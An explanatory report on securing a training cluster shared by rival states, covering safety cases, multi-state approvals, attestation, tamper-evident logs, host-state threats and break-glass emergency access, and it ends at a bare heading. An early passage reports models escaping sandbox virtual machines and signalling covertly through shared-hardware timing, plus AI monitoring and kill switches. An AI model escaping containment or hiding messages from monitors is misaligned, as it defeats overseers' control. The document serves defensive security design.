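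On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that any frontier reinforcement-learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice at the time.

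This is the closest published parallel to approving an envelope, although all the reviewers work for one company. On a shared cluster, a state that didn't propose the run could write the dissenting report. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Similarly, an envelope's approval should lapse if the states learn that the sandbox is insecure, even if nobody has changed any of the envelope's fields.

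By October 23, OpenAI had moved all its frontier training to a stored copy of the web. Anthropic had cut live internet access for its internal evaluations two weeks earlier. OpenAI then set teams of its strongest models to attack the new defences. Constantin reports that some escaped from the small virtual machines used as sandboxes, and others sent signals between machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI fixed flaws and added monitoring for the hidden signals, but expects future models to find more. The timing signals give rival states a good reason not to run a private job on hardware that another state's job is using.

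OpenAI has since made stopping a job much faster. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system now tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output also stops. A job also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November safety overview.

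The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to stop the job. Three governments could easily spend hours deciding, so a fast switch would be of little use on a shared cluster unless the states agreed beforehand on automatic triggers and on each state's right to order a pause.

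## Who controls the system that enforces approvals

An approval has no effect until a computer acts on it. Suppose states A, B and C agree that mounting weight storage requires approval from three people from two states. A server checks the signatures on each request and then mounts the storage. Anyone with root access to that server could edit the checking program to accept every request, and the storage could then be mounted without asking the approvers. Binary authorization could stop the edited program from starting, but whoever administers binary authorization could change that check too.

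The published designs for protecting this machinery mostly assume a single owner, so applying them to A, B and C is again design reasoning.

### The layers beneath an approval

| Layer | What its administrator could do | What limits that power |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, which confirms who is logging in | Invent a person or log in as someone else | Each state signs for its own people, and servers check those signatures directly |
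| Policy store, which holds the approval rules | Lower the number of approvals or change someone's recorded state | Servers accept only a policy that every state has signed |
| Signing keys | Forge approvals, credentials or software releases | Each state keeps its own keys in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Scheduler | Start an unapproved job, or put a rival's job on a chosen machine | Storage servers check the job's approval themselves before they release data |
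| Hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical machine | Read or alter the memory of any of them | Confidential computing, which encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never has |
| Firmware | Change what the machine does before the operating system starts | Signed firmware and attestation |
| Management controllers | Cut power, change start-up settings or replace firmware | A separate network, narrow commands that need approval, and a chip that checks start-up software |
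| Building | Cut power, swap parts or attach equipment to the machines | Guards and cameras from several states, which are only a partial answer |

Most of these controls can fail if someone takes over a lower layer of the system. For instance, an attacker who replaces the firmware on the policy server could make the server ignore every signature on the policy.

Signatures also don't show whether a policy is current. An administrator could restore last year's policy, which all three states signed, or withhold a new one that removes a stolen key. Policies therefore need version numbers and expiry dates, and servers should refuse to return to an older version. However, the cluster could stop working if the states fail to renew a policy before it expires.

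Google runs its cluster scheduler and some key-management services only on dedicated machines, so that no ordinary job shares hardware with them. A shared cluster would also have to protect data left on accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next user may be able to read an accelerator's memory if nobody properly clears it after a job. The cluster should clear the memory and check that it is clear before B's job starts on a machine that C has just used.

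The management network probably deserves the most attention. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise there can spread across a cluster, and recommends putting the network in the most sensitive category. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in management controllers, including insecure interfaces that give an attacker full remote access. Google puts a security chip between each machine's stored start-up software and the controller and processor that load it. The chip makes it harder to load altered software, but wouldn't stop an administrator from turning off the power.

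### Each state vouches for its own people

Scientists who share computers across borders already need to recognize each other's staff. *AI4EOSC* (Heredia, López García and colleagues, 2025) describes a research platform that joins clouds in Spain, Slovakia, Portugal, Turkey and Poland under one control plane. Platforms that span several institutions commonly use federated identity, in which each institution vouches for its own people.

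When a researcher from a Slovak institute logs in, the platform sends her to the institute's login page. The institute checks her password and returns a signed statement of who she is and where she works. The platform verifies the signature with the institute's public key, then decides what she may do. It never sees her password, and when she leaves her job, the institute can close one account to stop her from logging in to any platform that relies on its login page.

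An institution could also vouch for people who don't exist. A university would gain little from this, but a state on a shared cluster might gain a lot. Suppose A creates ten accounts and gives them all to one engineer. If a rule requires five people but ignores which states they come from (k = 5, m = 1), she can supply all five approvals herself. If the rule also requires two states (m = 2), she still needs someone from B or C to approve, because all ten accounts carry A's signature.

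The five-person rule still loses some of its value, because one person using four of A's accounts and one approver from B could satisfy it. The states could make this harder by enrolling approvers in person, with representatives of the other states present.

Counting states also limits the damage if an outsider breaks into A's identity provider, because the intruder can forge A's consent but not B's or C's.

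A central identity broker removes this protection. Many platforms use one so that each service doesn't have to deal with every institution separately. The broker checks the institution's statement and issues its own, and the services accept only the broker's statements. Whoever administers the broker could issue a statement that one of A's engineers works for B, which would have the same effect as changing her recorded state in the policy. A single nation could therefore use the broker to bypass the approval rule without changing it.

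Google keeps the identities of its machines, services and employees in one global namespace that its own infrastructure maintains, which is reasonable for a single employer. On a cluster with three member states, a storage server needs only three public keys to check each state's statements itself. It should accept state A's key only for statements about state A's people. A broker could still handle conveniences such as usernames.

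### Measured boot

B and C also need evidence that the storage server is running the checking program they agreed on. They can't get it by asking the operating system, because an altered operating system could give the expected answer. Measured boot solves this by recording each piece of software before it has a chance to run. Google described its version in May 2024:

1. A security chip called Titan starts first and hashes the boot firmware.
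2. The firmware hashes the system software, such as the kernel, before starting it.
3. The system software does the same for the programs above it.
4. If every measurement fits the policy for that machine, Titan makes the machine's credential available. Otherwise the credential stays encrypted.

A machine without its credential can't prove its identity to other machines, so it receives no work until Google's automated systems repair it.

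Security chips commonly combine the measurements into one running value. If r is the current value and m is the hash of the next piece of software, the chip calculates

r_new = H(r_old, m),

where H is a hash function. Software can add to this value but can't set it to a number of its choice. A harmful kernel therefore can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the kernel started.

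Secure boot, a related check, halts the machine if a piece of start-up software has no valid signature (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). An old kernel with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, but measured boot shows which version started. When Google repairs a flaw in its kernel, it issues new credentials that work only with the repaired version and revokes the old ones.

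The list of trusted signers also needs protection. Microsoft checks at boot that only trusted parties can change what counts as trusted software. It also checks that debugging tools, which could give someone unrestricted access to memory, are off.

Google fills every role in its own system. It designs the chip, endorses the chip's key during manufacture, sets the policy and issues the credentials. If the host institution did all this on a shared cluster, the other states would have to take its word for what the machines were running.

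### A verifier in each state

The internet standards body IETF (2020) separates the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. One verifier isn't always enough. *Handling multiple verifiers in RATS architecture* (Giannetsos and Birkholz, 2024) proposes that the relying party combine results from several verifiers, in case one behaves inconsistently. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways for several verifiers to assess a complex system together.

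A shared cluster could give each state its own verifier. Before a server opens the weight storage, it would go through these steps:

1. Each verifier sends the server a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
2. The server's security hardware signs a report with the measurements, the three numbers and a new public key. The matching private key never leaves the server's protected memory.
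3. Each verifier checks that the signature belongs to a chip on the project's list, that its own number is in the report, and that the measurements match approved software.
4. The states have split the storage key among themselves, and each satisfied state sends its part in a form that only this server can decrypt.

If the server has loaded an altered kernel, B and C withhold their parts, even if A's verifier approves it. Each verifier should run in its own state, because the host could tamper with any machine in its building. This requires a link out of the cluster, but the messages are tiny, so the link can be made far too slow to carry model weights.

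All three verifiers still depend on NVIDIA, which made the chips. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the company fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA's online service then compares the GPU's evidence with reference values before the machine receives any secrets. If the states used only this service, an American company would be their sole verifier. Running their own verifiers avoids this, but they would still need NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and the GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

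A government might order a manufacturer to sign harmful firmware. The verifiers could catch this if they accept only specific versions, because the new firmware would produce a different measurement. The manufacturer might instead certify a fake chip that reports false measurements. Checking each chip against the list of known chips helps to catch this. Google similarly uses the unique keys in its Titan chips to trust only the chips it expects in its data centres. Neither precaution would help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the genuine keys or built a hidden flaw into the chip.

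Attestation can also go out of date. NVIDIA describes it as typically a one-time event at startup, so a machine could pass on Monday and be attacked on Thursday with the storage key still in its memory. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification instead. On a shared cluster, the key could expire every hour unless the machine passes attestation again.

### What current accelerators can't guarantee

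The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can block the host machine from accessing their memory, regardless of what software the host is running. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators fall short of this because their memory isolation and code verification rely on protected features of the CPU. The states would therefore also have to trust the CPU's manufacturer. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a research design that avoids this dependence on the CPU.

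Physical attacks are a more serious gap for a cluster on a rival's territory. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial suppliers do not intend their products to resist such attacks. Data must also be unencrypted inside the chip during computation, so the draft asks for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, possibly including automatic erasure of sensitive data.

Outsiders find it hard to check the existing protections. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA. A verifier also has to check which mode a machine is using, because in one multi-GPU mode NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance.

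Confidential computing slows training on a single server, but by a tolerable amount. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models on eight GPUs with the protections on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they changed nothing else between the runs. Training took about 11 to 13 percent longer in two configurations, which would add about a week to a 60-day run. It took 24 percent longer in a third, which used lower-precision numbers. Nearly all the delay came from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

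Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across many servers, which a large run needs. On the system they tested, the protected mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data has to go through the CPU at each end, over an encrypted path that carries about ten gigabytes a second. A newer hardware standard could make this unnecessary once processors, GPUs and network cards all support it. The protected mode also disables detailed profiling tools, because they could leak data, so engineers would have less information when a joint run slows down.

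NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection from eight GPUs to a rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says manufacturers are now shipping systems based on it. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would still need 139 such racks. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) mentions a solution for several machines, but its list of challenges still includes attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system.

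RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the narrower task of running finished models. It argues that data centres built for this could reach SL5 with proven technology. They would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Training software changes too often for this approach.

### Logs that no state can quietly rewrite

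Attestation shows what a machine loaded, but the states also need a record of what people did with it. An administrator can edit an ordinary log file. An append-only log allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The states can make any change visible by using the hash of each entry to calculate the hash of the next. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | New hash |
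|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 asks to mount weight storage on server 212 | none | 4c1e |
| 2 | B1 and C1 approve | 4c1e | 9b70 |
| 3 | Server 212 mounts the storage | 9b70 | e25d |

If an administrator later changes "server 212" to "server 300" in entry 1, that entry's hash is no longer 4c1e, so it doesn't match the hash recorded in entry 2. If he deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 contains the hash of an entry that no longer exists.

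He could also recalculate every hash after making his change. The new chain would be consistent, but it would no longer end in e25d. If B and C had each received a copy of the log when it ended in e25d, they would notice the difference at once. Every state therefore needs its own copy, on machines it controls.

Deleting the newest entry is easier. Without entry 3, the first two entries still match, and only someone who has received entry 3 can tell it is missing. If the states exchange copies every minute, an administrator has at most a minute to remove an entry unnoticed. He might also send one version to B and another to C, so B and C have to compare their latest hashes directly. If the log server signs each hash, two signed versions of the same entry prove that it produced both.

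Someone with root access could mount the storage without writing to the log, and the hash chain would not reveal the omission because every hash would still match. Google reduces this risk by recording remote logins both on the machine and at a central gateway. A shared cluster could go further by having B release its part of the storage key only after the request has appeared in B's own copy of the log.

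With that condition, the log helps prevent unrecorded access. Otherwise it can only reveal what has already happened, such as the theft of a checkpoint. Signature checks and withheld keys can prevent the copying. Logs are more useful against repeated misconduct, or where a state has a reputation to lose.

Rivals may not want to share every detail. C could put only a hash of a sensitive command in the common log and reveal the command itself during an investigation. C should add a random number to the command before hashing it. Otherwise, A could guess the command by hashing likely ones and comparing the results.

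### What the host state can do

Guo and Tomlinson leave to a separate project the security of the building, its power and cooling, and the people who work there. On a shared cluster, these give the host state its greatest advantages. It can turn off the electricity, refuse visas to foreign engineers, order its own citizens to cooperate, or send in soldiers.

Google faces a smaller version of this problem when it rents space in someone else's building, where it installs its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks, independent of the operator's. Guest states could do the same and send the recordings home. The SL5 draft bans conferencing equipment, including cameras and microphones, from its protected areas, so the states would have to agree on which cameras to allow and where. The guest states' own guards could also accompany technicians who open a server. These measures would make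 secret tampering harder, but they couldn't stop an open seizure.

Small acts of tampering may be harder to deal with than a seizure. A technician could attach a device to the wires between a server's processor and its security chip, then wait for the processor to receive a decrypted credential. Google plans for this attack and was still developing a standard defence against it in 2024. Google's *Titan hardware chip* says that standard security chips can be vulnerable to it. The states should therefore inspect servers when they arrive, after every repair, and after any unexplained interruption in the cameras.

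If the host seizes the cluster, it can't read encrypted checkpoints unless it obtains enough of the key. Machines it restarts with altered software fail attestation, so the other states' verifiers refuse their requests. Copies of the log held abroad still contain everything they received before the seizure.

Machines already running are much less secure. They passed attestation before the soldiers arrived, and they hold the keys and weights for the current job. The host can keep the power on and take its time attacking the hardware. Keys that must be renewed every hour would reduce this risk, because an intact server would erase its key and stop the job if renewal failed. But the host might have prepared its attack in advance, and any long break in communications would also stop a legitimate run. A two-hour cable fault would idle 10,000 accelerators for one to two hours each, losing up to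 20,000 accelerator-hours.

Neither encryption nor attestation can keep the cluster available to the other states. The host state could also erase the machines, install its own software and train its own models. If the cluster had 10,000 accelerators, the host would gain 240,000 accelerator-hours a day without stealing any weights.

The other states can at least avoid losing the joint model by keeping encrypted checkpoints at home. Under the 100-megabit traffic cap discussed earlier, sending each copy would take almost two days, so it may be quicker to send an encrypted drive by courier. With weekly deliveries, they would lose about a week of training plus transit time, and they would still need another cluster to continue the run.

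## Emergency access inside one company

Controls that keep intruders out of a training cluster can also keep out the people who need to repair it. Suppose a company's checkpoint service starts writing corrupt files at three in the morning. An engineer has a one-line fix, but the deployment check rejects unreviewed code, and the only reviewer on duty isn't answering. If the training run crashes before someone installs the fix, the company will lose all the training since the last good checkpoint.

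Companies keep break-glass access for such moments. The name covers several mechanisms, and which one the engineer needs depends on what has failed.

### What has failed

In the corrupt-checkpoint case, the access system works but the review is too slow. The engineer needs to skip only the review, and the other checks can stay in place.

The approval system can also fail. Barrett and colleagues describe a bad update that makes the authorization system refuse legitimate requests on a large scale. Someone then has to get around the system to repair it, so Barrett and colleagues define break-glass as a mechanism that bypasses it completely.

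A lockout occurs when the access system keeps legitimate administrators out. Microsoft's guidance for Entra ID, its identity service, lists causes such as a failed identity provider, a phone network outage that prevents staff from confirming a login, and the departure of the last person with top-level access. Approval rules can also cause a lockout if every administrator has only eligible membership, which requires approval to activate. If the chosen approvers have all left the directory, nobody can approve an activation. The same happens if the company never chose approvers, because active administrators are the default approvers and there are none.

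During an attack, a bypass may help the attacker more than the defenders. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues on Google's practice, warns that cleaning up too early can tip off an intruder, who may also be reading the responders' chat. Defenders mainly need to remove access quickly. For example, if they suspect someone has stolen the keys, they can send every machine a new list of revoked certificates.

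The table matches each emergency with a suitable route. The last row is partly design reasoning.

| Emergency | Suitable route | Does a second person approve first? |
|---|---|---|
| A service is failing and review is too slow | Quick approval of one command, or a flag that lets unreviewed code run | Yes for the command; Google's account of the flag mentions only a justification |
| The approval system is down | The flag, if only the deployment check has failed; otherwise a bypass from a secure room | Not through the failed system |
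| Administrators can't log in | Keys or accounts kept outside the normal login system | Not through software, although two people can guard the keys |
| An attack is under way | Revoking credentials; approved access for repairs | Yes for repairs, but one defender should be able to revoke access |

### Google's break-glass rules

Barrett and colleagues would generally give break-glass access only to site reliability engineers. Researchers and developers wouldn't have it, even for services they wrote.

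Being on Google's network normally gives nobody extra access. If the system that checks people and devices fails, there has to be another way to distinguish engineers from intruders, so the bypass should work only from "panic rooms", which have additional physical access controls. A remote attacker with an engineer's password would then have to get into one of these rooms. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony that a strategy of distrusting network location relies on it in an emergency. Panic rooms also offer little protection against misuse by engineers who are allowed to enter them.

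They recommend that every use be closely monitored and that the teams responsible for production test the mechanism regularly. Staff need testing as much as the technology does. Joyner and colleagues warn that stressed people using unfamiliar tools can make a working break-glass system useless. Google therefore built an emergency mode into extensions for Chrome, the browser its staff already used for remote access. Joyner and colleagues also suggest requiring exercises at set intervals, for which a team lead can send reminders and excuse anyone who regularly does equivalent work.

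### Running code that nobody has reviewed

At Google, an engineer with an urgent one-line fix can run it before review by submitting the job with an emergency response flag and a written justification. Binary authorization would normally block the unreviewed code. The flag also lets legitimate jobs start if binary authorization breaks and blocks them.

The system logs details of the job, the engineer's justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code. Investigators need the snapshot because she could later edit or delete her own copy. The system also alerts Google's central security team and the team that owns the service identity. The owners can judge whether the fix makes sense. The security team provides an independent check if she belongs to the owning team and her colleagues trust her too readily.

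The job runs without waiting for anyone to read the alerts. Over the fast connection in the earlier example, a harmful version of the checkpoint service could send out a whole model in under half an hour. The security team would have to notice the alert, understand the code and stop the job before then. Limits on outbound traffic should therefore stay in force when someone uses the flag.

### A second person, even in an emergency

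Google has a stricter rule for foundational services, its most security-critical ones. Even in an emergency, nobody gets access to them without another employee's approval.

People make dangerous mistakes under pressure, so requiring a second person's approval can help even when a critical service is failing and an extra step may seem reckless. Joyner and colleagues mention an internal analysis of Google's outages from 2015 through 2018. It attributed a meaningful fraction, though not most, to one person's action that no engineering or procedural safety check covered. The analysis doesn't show how many of these actions a second person would have caught, but a colleague can spot a mistyped server name in seconds.

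An insider may also cause an emergency on purpose by crashing a service. Google's rule that some requests must refer to an emergency in progress doesn't prevent this, because the emergency is real. If people could act alone in emergencies, the insider would gain access. An approver can at least ask why restarting the service requires access to its data.

Approval can also be quick, as it is on Beekley and Bird's team. Barrett and colleagues see multi-party authorization as a way to speed up incident response, because a colleague's approval can replace a code review that depends on the repository and its tools. If the repository is down, two engineers can still make the repair together, and neither needs broad access alone. For an unforeseen repair, the colleague can approve a broader grant, which works as a two-person break-glass mechanism.

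If servers accept only approved sessions, Google cannot log in to its own machines when the approval system is unreachable. Google therefore makes one exception, which allows one person to open a shell without anyone's approval during such a lockout.

Google staff use special SSH keys for emergency access. Google generates the keys through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so an intruder on the network can't simply copy them. It also logs a complete transcript of every session. The offline storage probably matters more than the transcript, because an insider has to get hold of the hardware before logging in. Google doesn't say how many people that takes. If it took two, one person could still log in alone, but only after someone else had helped them get the key.

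Google's accounts also leave unclear whether an engineer acting alone can use the emergency flag on a foundational service. The rule for these services forbids unilateral access, but the description of the flag mentions no approver. An engineer who could run unreviewed code under a foundational service's identity would have much the same power as one with a shell. Perhaps these services don't accept the flag, or a second person has to approve its use. A company that copies the design should settle this explicitly.

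### Facebook's outage in October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network called the backbone. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to check how much backbone capacity was available. The command instead disconnected every data centre, according to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool prevented it from doing so.

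The company's DNS servers then made things worse. They are designed to stop advertising their location to the internet when they can't reach the data centres, since a lost connection usually means something is wrong with the site. This time the whole backbone was down, so all the servers stopped advertising their location and couldn't be found, even though they were still running.

Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate backup network was down too. Many of their tools for investigating outages had also stopped working because they needed DNS. The company had to send people to the buildings, which are deliberately hard to enter. The hardware and routers inside were designed to be hard to change even with physical access. The card key system had also stopped working, according to Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive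 Monday outage*, though Facebook's account doesn't mention this. The engineers could restore the backbone only after activating the secure access procedures, which took extra time.

Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restarting everything at once could have endangered the electrical systems. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though it had never simulated the loss of the backbone. It brought its services back without another systemwide failure.

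Janardhan, who wrote the account, thought much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery. This is a good defence of deliberately making the buildings and routers hard to tamper with, but a weaker defence of making the repair tools depend on the company's own DNS, which had no obvious security benefit.

### Google's password manager and the power drill

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) begins with an outage at Google on September 27, 2012. The transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed. Employees looked for the new password in an internal password manager that Google had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The traffic overwhelmed the main copy of the service. A load balancer then redirected the traffic to the second copy, which quickly failed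 too. The service had run for five years without an outage, so the engineer on call had no experience repairing it.

Restarting the service required a smart card, and the cards were in safes. Engineers in Australia couldn't open their safe because its combination was in the password manager. A colleague in California had memorized the combination to another safe and retrieved a card, but it produced an error and the service still wouldn't start. The Australians spent an hour drilling into their safe, but their cards produced the same error. It took the team another hour to realize that a green light on the card reader didn't mean the card was in correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

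Drilling the safe was unnecessary, since the Californian card would have worked if inserted the right way up. One rehearsal in those five years would probably have revealed both the missing combination and the misleading light. Google's offline keys for lockouts need rehearsal too, because staff hardly ever use them either.

### Finding circular dependence before a failure

In both cases, the engineers needed the failed system to repair it. To restore Google's password manager, they needed a card from a safe whose combination was stored in the password manager. At Facebook, they needed their tools to repair the backbone, but the tools depended on DNS, which depended on the backbone. They worked around this by using things outside the failed systems, such as a colleague's memory and a trip to the building.

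Engineers can look for circular dependencies in advance by listing everything they would need to repair a system, then everything those things need. If the system itself appears on the list, they need another way to repair it. For instance, a training cluster's approval service might run as an ordinary job. If the scheduler crashes, the approval service could stop too, and nobody could approve the scheduler's repair. Running the approval service on separate machines would remove this dependency.

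Joyner and colleagues say that emergency credentials can't depend on single sign-on or federated identity, unless the company has a simpler version with few dependencies. These credentials may be less convenient, but their access rules should be just as strict. Responders also need a way to talk when the usual chat service fails. A phone conference may not be independent enough, because many phone systems now run over the internet. Google puts self-contained copies of critical services on racks in different regions. Responders can start with the racks they can still reach and work outwards, although teams that can't talk to one another may make conflicting changes.

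Short-lived credentials create a less obvious dependence because they have to be renewed. Joyner and colleagues call them a "time bomb" if an outage outlasts them. Suppose an emergency credential lasts 24 hours and an engineer renews it only when it expires. If a six-hour outage starts at a random moment and prevents renewal, the chance that her credential expires before the outage ends is 6/24, or 25 percent. If credentials last 48 hours and she renews hers every day, she always has at least 24 hours left when an outage starts. But a thief could then use a stolen credential for up to two days.

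### Should emergency accounts be permanent?

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with permanent top-level access, which avoids the problem of expiry. The accounts should not belong to any particular employee or depend on an outside identity provider. Administrators exempt them from access policies that could block a login. The accounts still need strong authentication, such as a physical security key, but the method should differ from the one other administrators use.

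Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, with dual-control procedures so that one person can't take a credential alone. Every login should trigger an alert. The company should test the accounts at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff, and change a safe's combination when someone with access to it leaves.

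According to Estrin's *Introduction to Break-Glass in Cloud Environments*, Amazon similarly recommends keeping two standing user accounts in case the identity provider fails, and changing their passwords after each use.

Bistolfi and colleagues consider permanent emergency access fundamentally flawed. Their emergency accounts have no standing rights and can only request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and activating the access immediately alerts the security team. The access ends automatically after a very short time.

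They cite the Microsoft breach mentioned earlier, in which they say the attackers used an account with exactly this type of access. They also describe that account as an old test account, though. The breach is a good reason to remove forgotten accounts, but it is weak evidence about the risk of an emergency account whose security key is in a safe.

Their design also depends on a working approval system, so it wouldn't help in the lockout that Microsoft describes. Estrin's general rules have the same weakness because he prefers a central identity provider to local accounts. Amazon's standing users exist in case that provider fails.

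Temporary access is better when a service is failing but approvals still work. For lockouts, a company needs at least one credential that works without the approval system, and retrieving it should require two people. Limiting what the credential opens would help, but the second person would still be necessary, because even a credential that opened only the approval servers would let its holder forge approvals for everything else.

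### Reviewing emergency access afterwards

When an emergency account triggers an alert, Microsoft advises preserving the logs and deciding whether the login was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. Reviewers then compare what the person did with what the emergency required.

Google typically leaves reviews of break-glass access to individual teams. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a weekly meeting where a team reviews the past week's uses. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps opening an unusual resource she probably doesn't need. But their friendship may make them less objective, and they see only their own services. An intruder who moves between teams might cause only one or two odd events in each. Google therefore has a central team look for security breaches, and that team can add alerts that few employees know about.

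Frequent break-glass access often means the normal tools are missing something. If engineers break the glass every week to clear a full disk, they need a narrow command for clearing disks. Until they have one, each emergency session bypasses some or all of the safety checks and gives them another chance to make a mistake. Discussing each case in front of colleagues puts some pressure on engineers to improve the normal tools.

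Keeping emergency access rare also makes careful review practical. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 200 sessions a month would take more than 33 hours, while reviewing five would take 50 minutes. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values auditing, reviewers may approve everything automatically and break-glass access may become routine.

### Urgent patches in late 2026

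Companies struggle to keep emergency changes rare when they have to fix many security flaws quickly. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that AI tools are uncovering new vulnerabilities, and organizations are rushing to patch them before hackers can use them. The patches can cause faults of their own. The US government said it had no indication that the latest outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

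The connection with patching is clearest at the NSA, where an outage hit a classified communications network. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to patching of PHP, software that runs many websites, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. More may follow, and *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers cybersecurity expert Nicole Perlroth's warning of a "vulnpocalypse".

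These reports don't show how often organizations used break-glass access to install the patches. But a company that installs several urgent patches a week can't treat each one as a rare exception. Its security team would soon get used to the alerts and could miss a malicious change among the legitimate changes.

Joyner and colleagues recommend sending urgent updates through the normal system, but faster. Google learned this from its own Linux software, which it used to update once a month with one standard package of files. Security patches had to go out as exceptions, and these multiplied until the monthly schedule made little sense. Google then began releasing each software package separately. Engineers can now speed up an urgent release by adjusting its rate limits and approving it to go ahead of the others.

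A cluster of 1,250 servers that normally updates 50 a day would take 25 days to update fully. For an urgent patch, the company could keep the code review, the signature check and a short trial, then update all the remaining servers the same day. The engineer wouldn't need to bypass anything. But a fault that appears only after a day would affect 50 servers at the normal speed and all 1,250 at the higher one, so a second person should approve the speed as well as the patch.

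Going back to the old version would also bring back the security flaw. The company has to choose between running a vulnerable cluster and stopping training until it has a better patch. If the cluster has no connection to the internet and the flaw can be exploited only from outside, it is probably safe for the company to update more slowly.

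## Emergency access on a shared cluster without a single-nation bypass

When everyone is locked out of Google's machines, one engineer can open a shell without approval. States A, B and C can't copy that exception on a shared cluster. If one of A's engineers can use an emergency route alone, A's government can use it too by pretending there is an emergency. If the route needs approval from all three states, it fails when any one of them refuses or can't answer, so any state can keep the cluster down by staying silent.

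No published design covers emergency access among rival states, so the rules below for A, B and C come from design reasoning. A few working systems with several keyholders provide evidence on parts of the problem.

### Availability and misuse with three states

Suppose, for illustration, that each state's approvers answer in time with probability 0.95 and that each state is compromised with probability 0.02. A state is compromised if an attacker can obtain its approval, whether through a stolen key, a bribed official or a government that decides to cheat. Assume for now that the states are independent, so one state's silence or compromise doesn't make another's more likely.

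| States that must approve | Chance of approval in time | Chance that compromised states can satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 − 0.05³ = 0.9999 | 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% |
| Any two | 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993 | 0.02³ + 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.12% |
| All three | 0.95³ = 0.857 | 0.02³ = 0.0008% |

In the middle row, 0.95³ is the chance that all three states answer. The other term is the chance that exactly two answer, and it includes a factor of three because any of the three states could be the one that doesn't.

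Requiring two states instead of one lowers availability by less than one percentage point and makes misuse about 50 times less likely. Requiring all three makes misuse about 150 times less likely than requiring two, but fails in one emergency out of seven. Requiring two of three therefore looks best, but that conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

Suppose state A hosts the cluster. A cut cable or a failed login service can disconnect the cluster from B and C at once, and may itself be the emergency. If this happens in one emergency out of five, the two-state rule succeeds only 0.8 × 0.993 = 79 percent of the time. A one-state rule would still work in about 99 percent of emergencies, but during such an outage the approving state would always be the host.

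Invented emergencies have a larger effect on the misuse figures, because a compromised state can deceive an honest one instead of needing a second compromised state. Suppose an honest state believes a well-prepared false emergency 30 percent of the time. The chance that exactly one state is compromised is 3 × 0.02 × 0.98² = 5.8 percent, and the chance that it deceives at least one of the other two is 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent. Multiplying these gives 2.9 percent, and adding the table's 0.12 percent gives about 3.1 percent, some 26 times the original figure. Under the three-state rule, misuse rises from 0.0008 percent to about 0.55 percent, or 1.8 percent if both honest states rely on the same false readings.

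The attacker also chooses when to fake an emergency. A could wait until C's approvers are on a plane and B's most trusting engineer is on duty. The states should therefore assume that someone will eventually approve a false emergency, and limit what that approval allows.

### Stopping, restoring and altering

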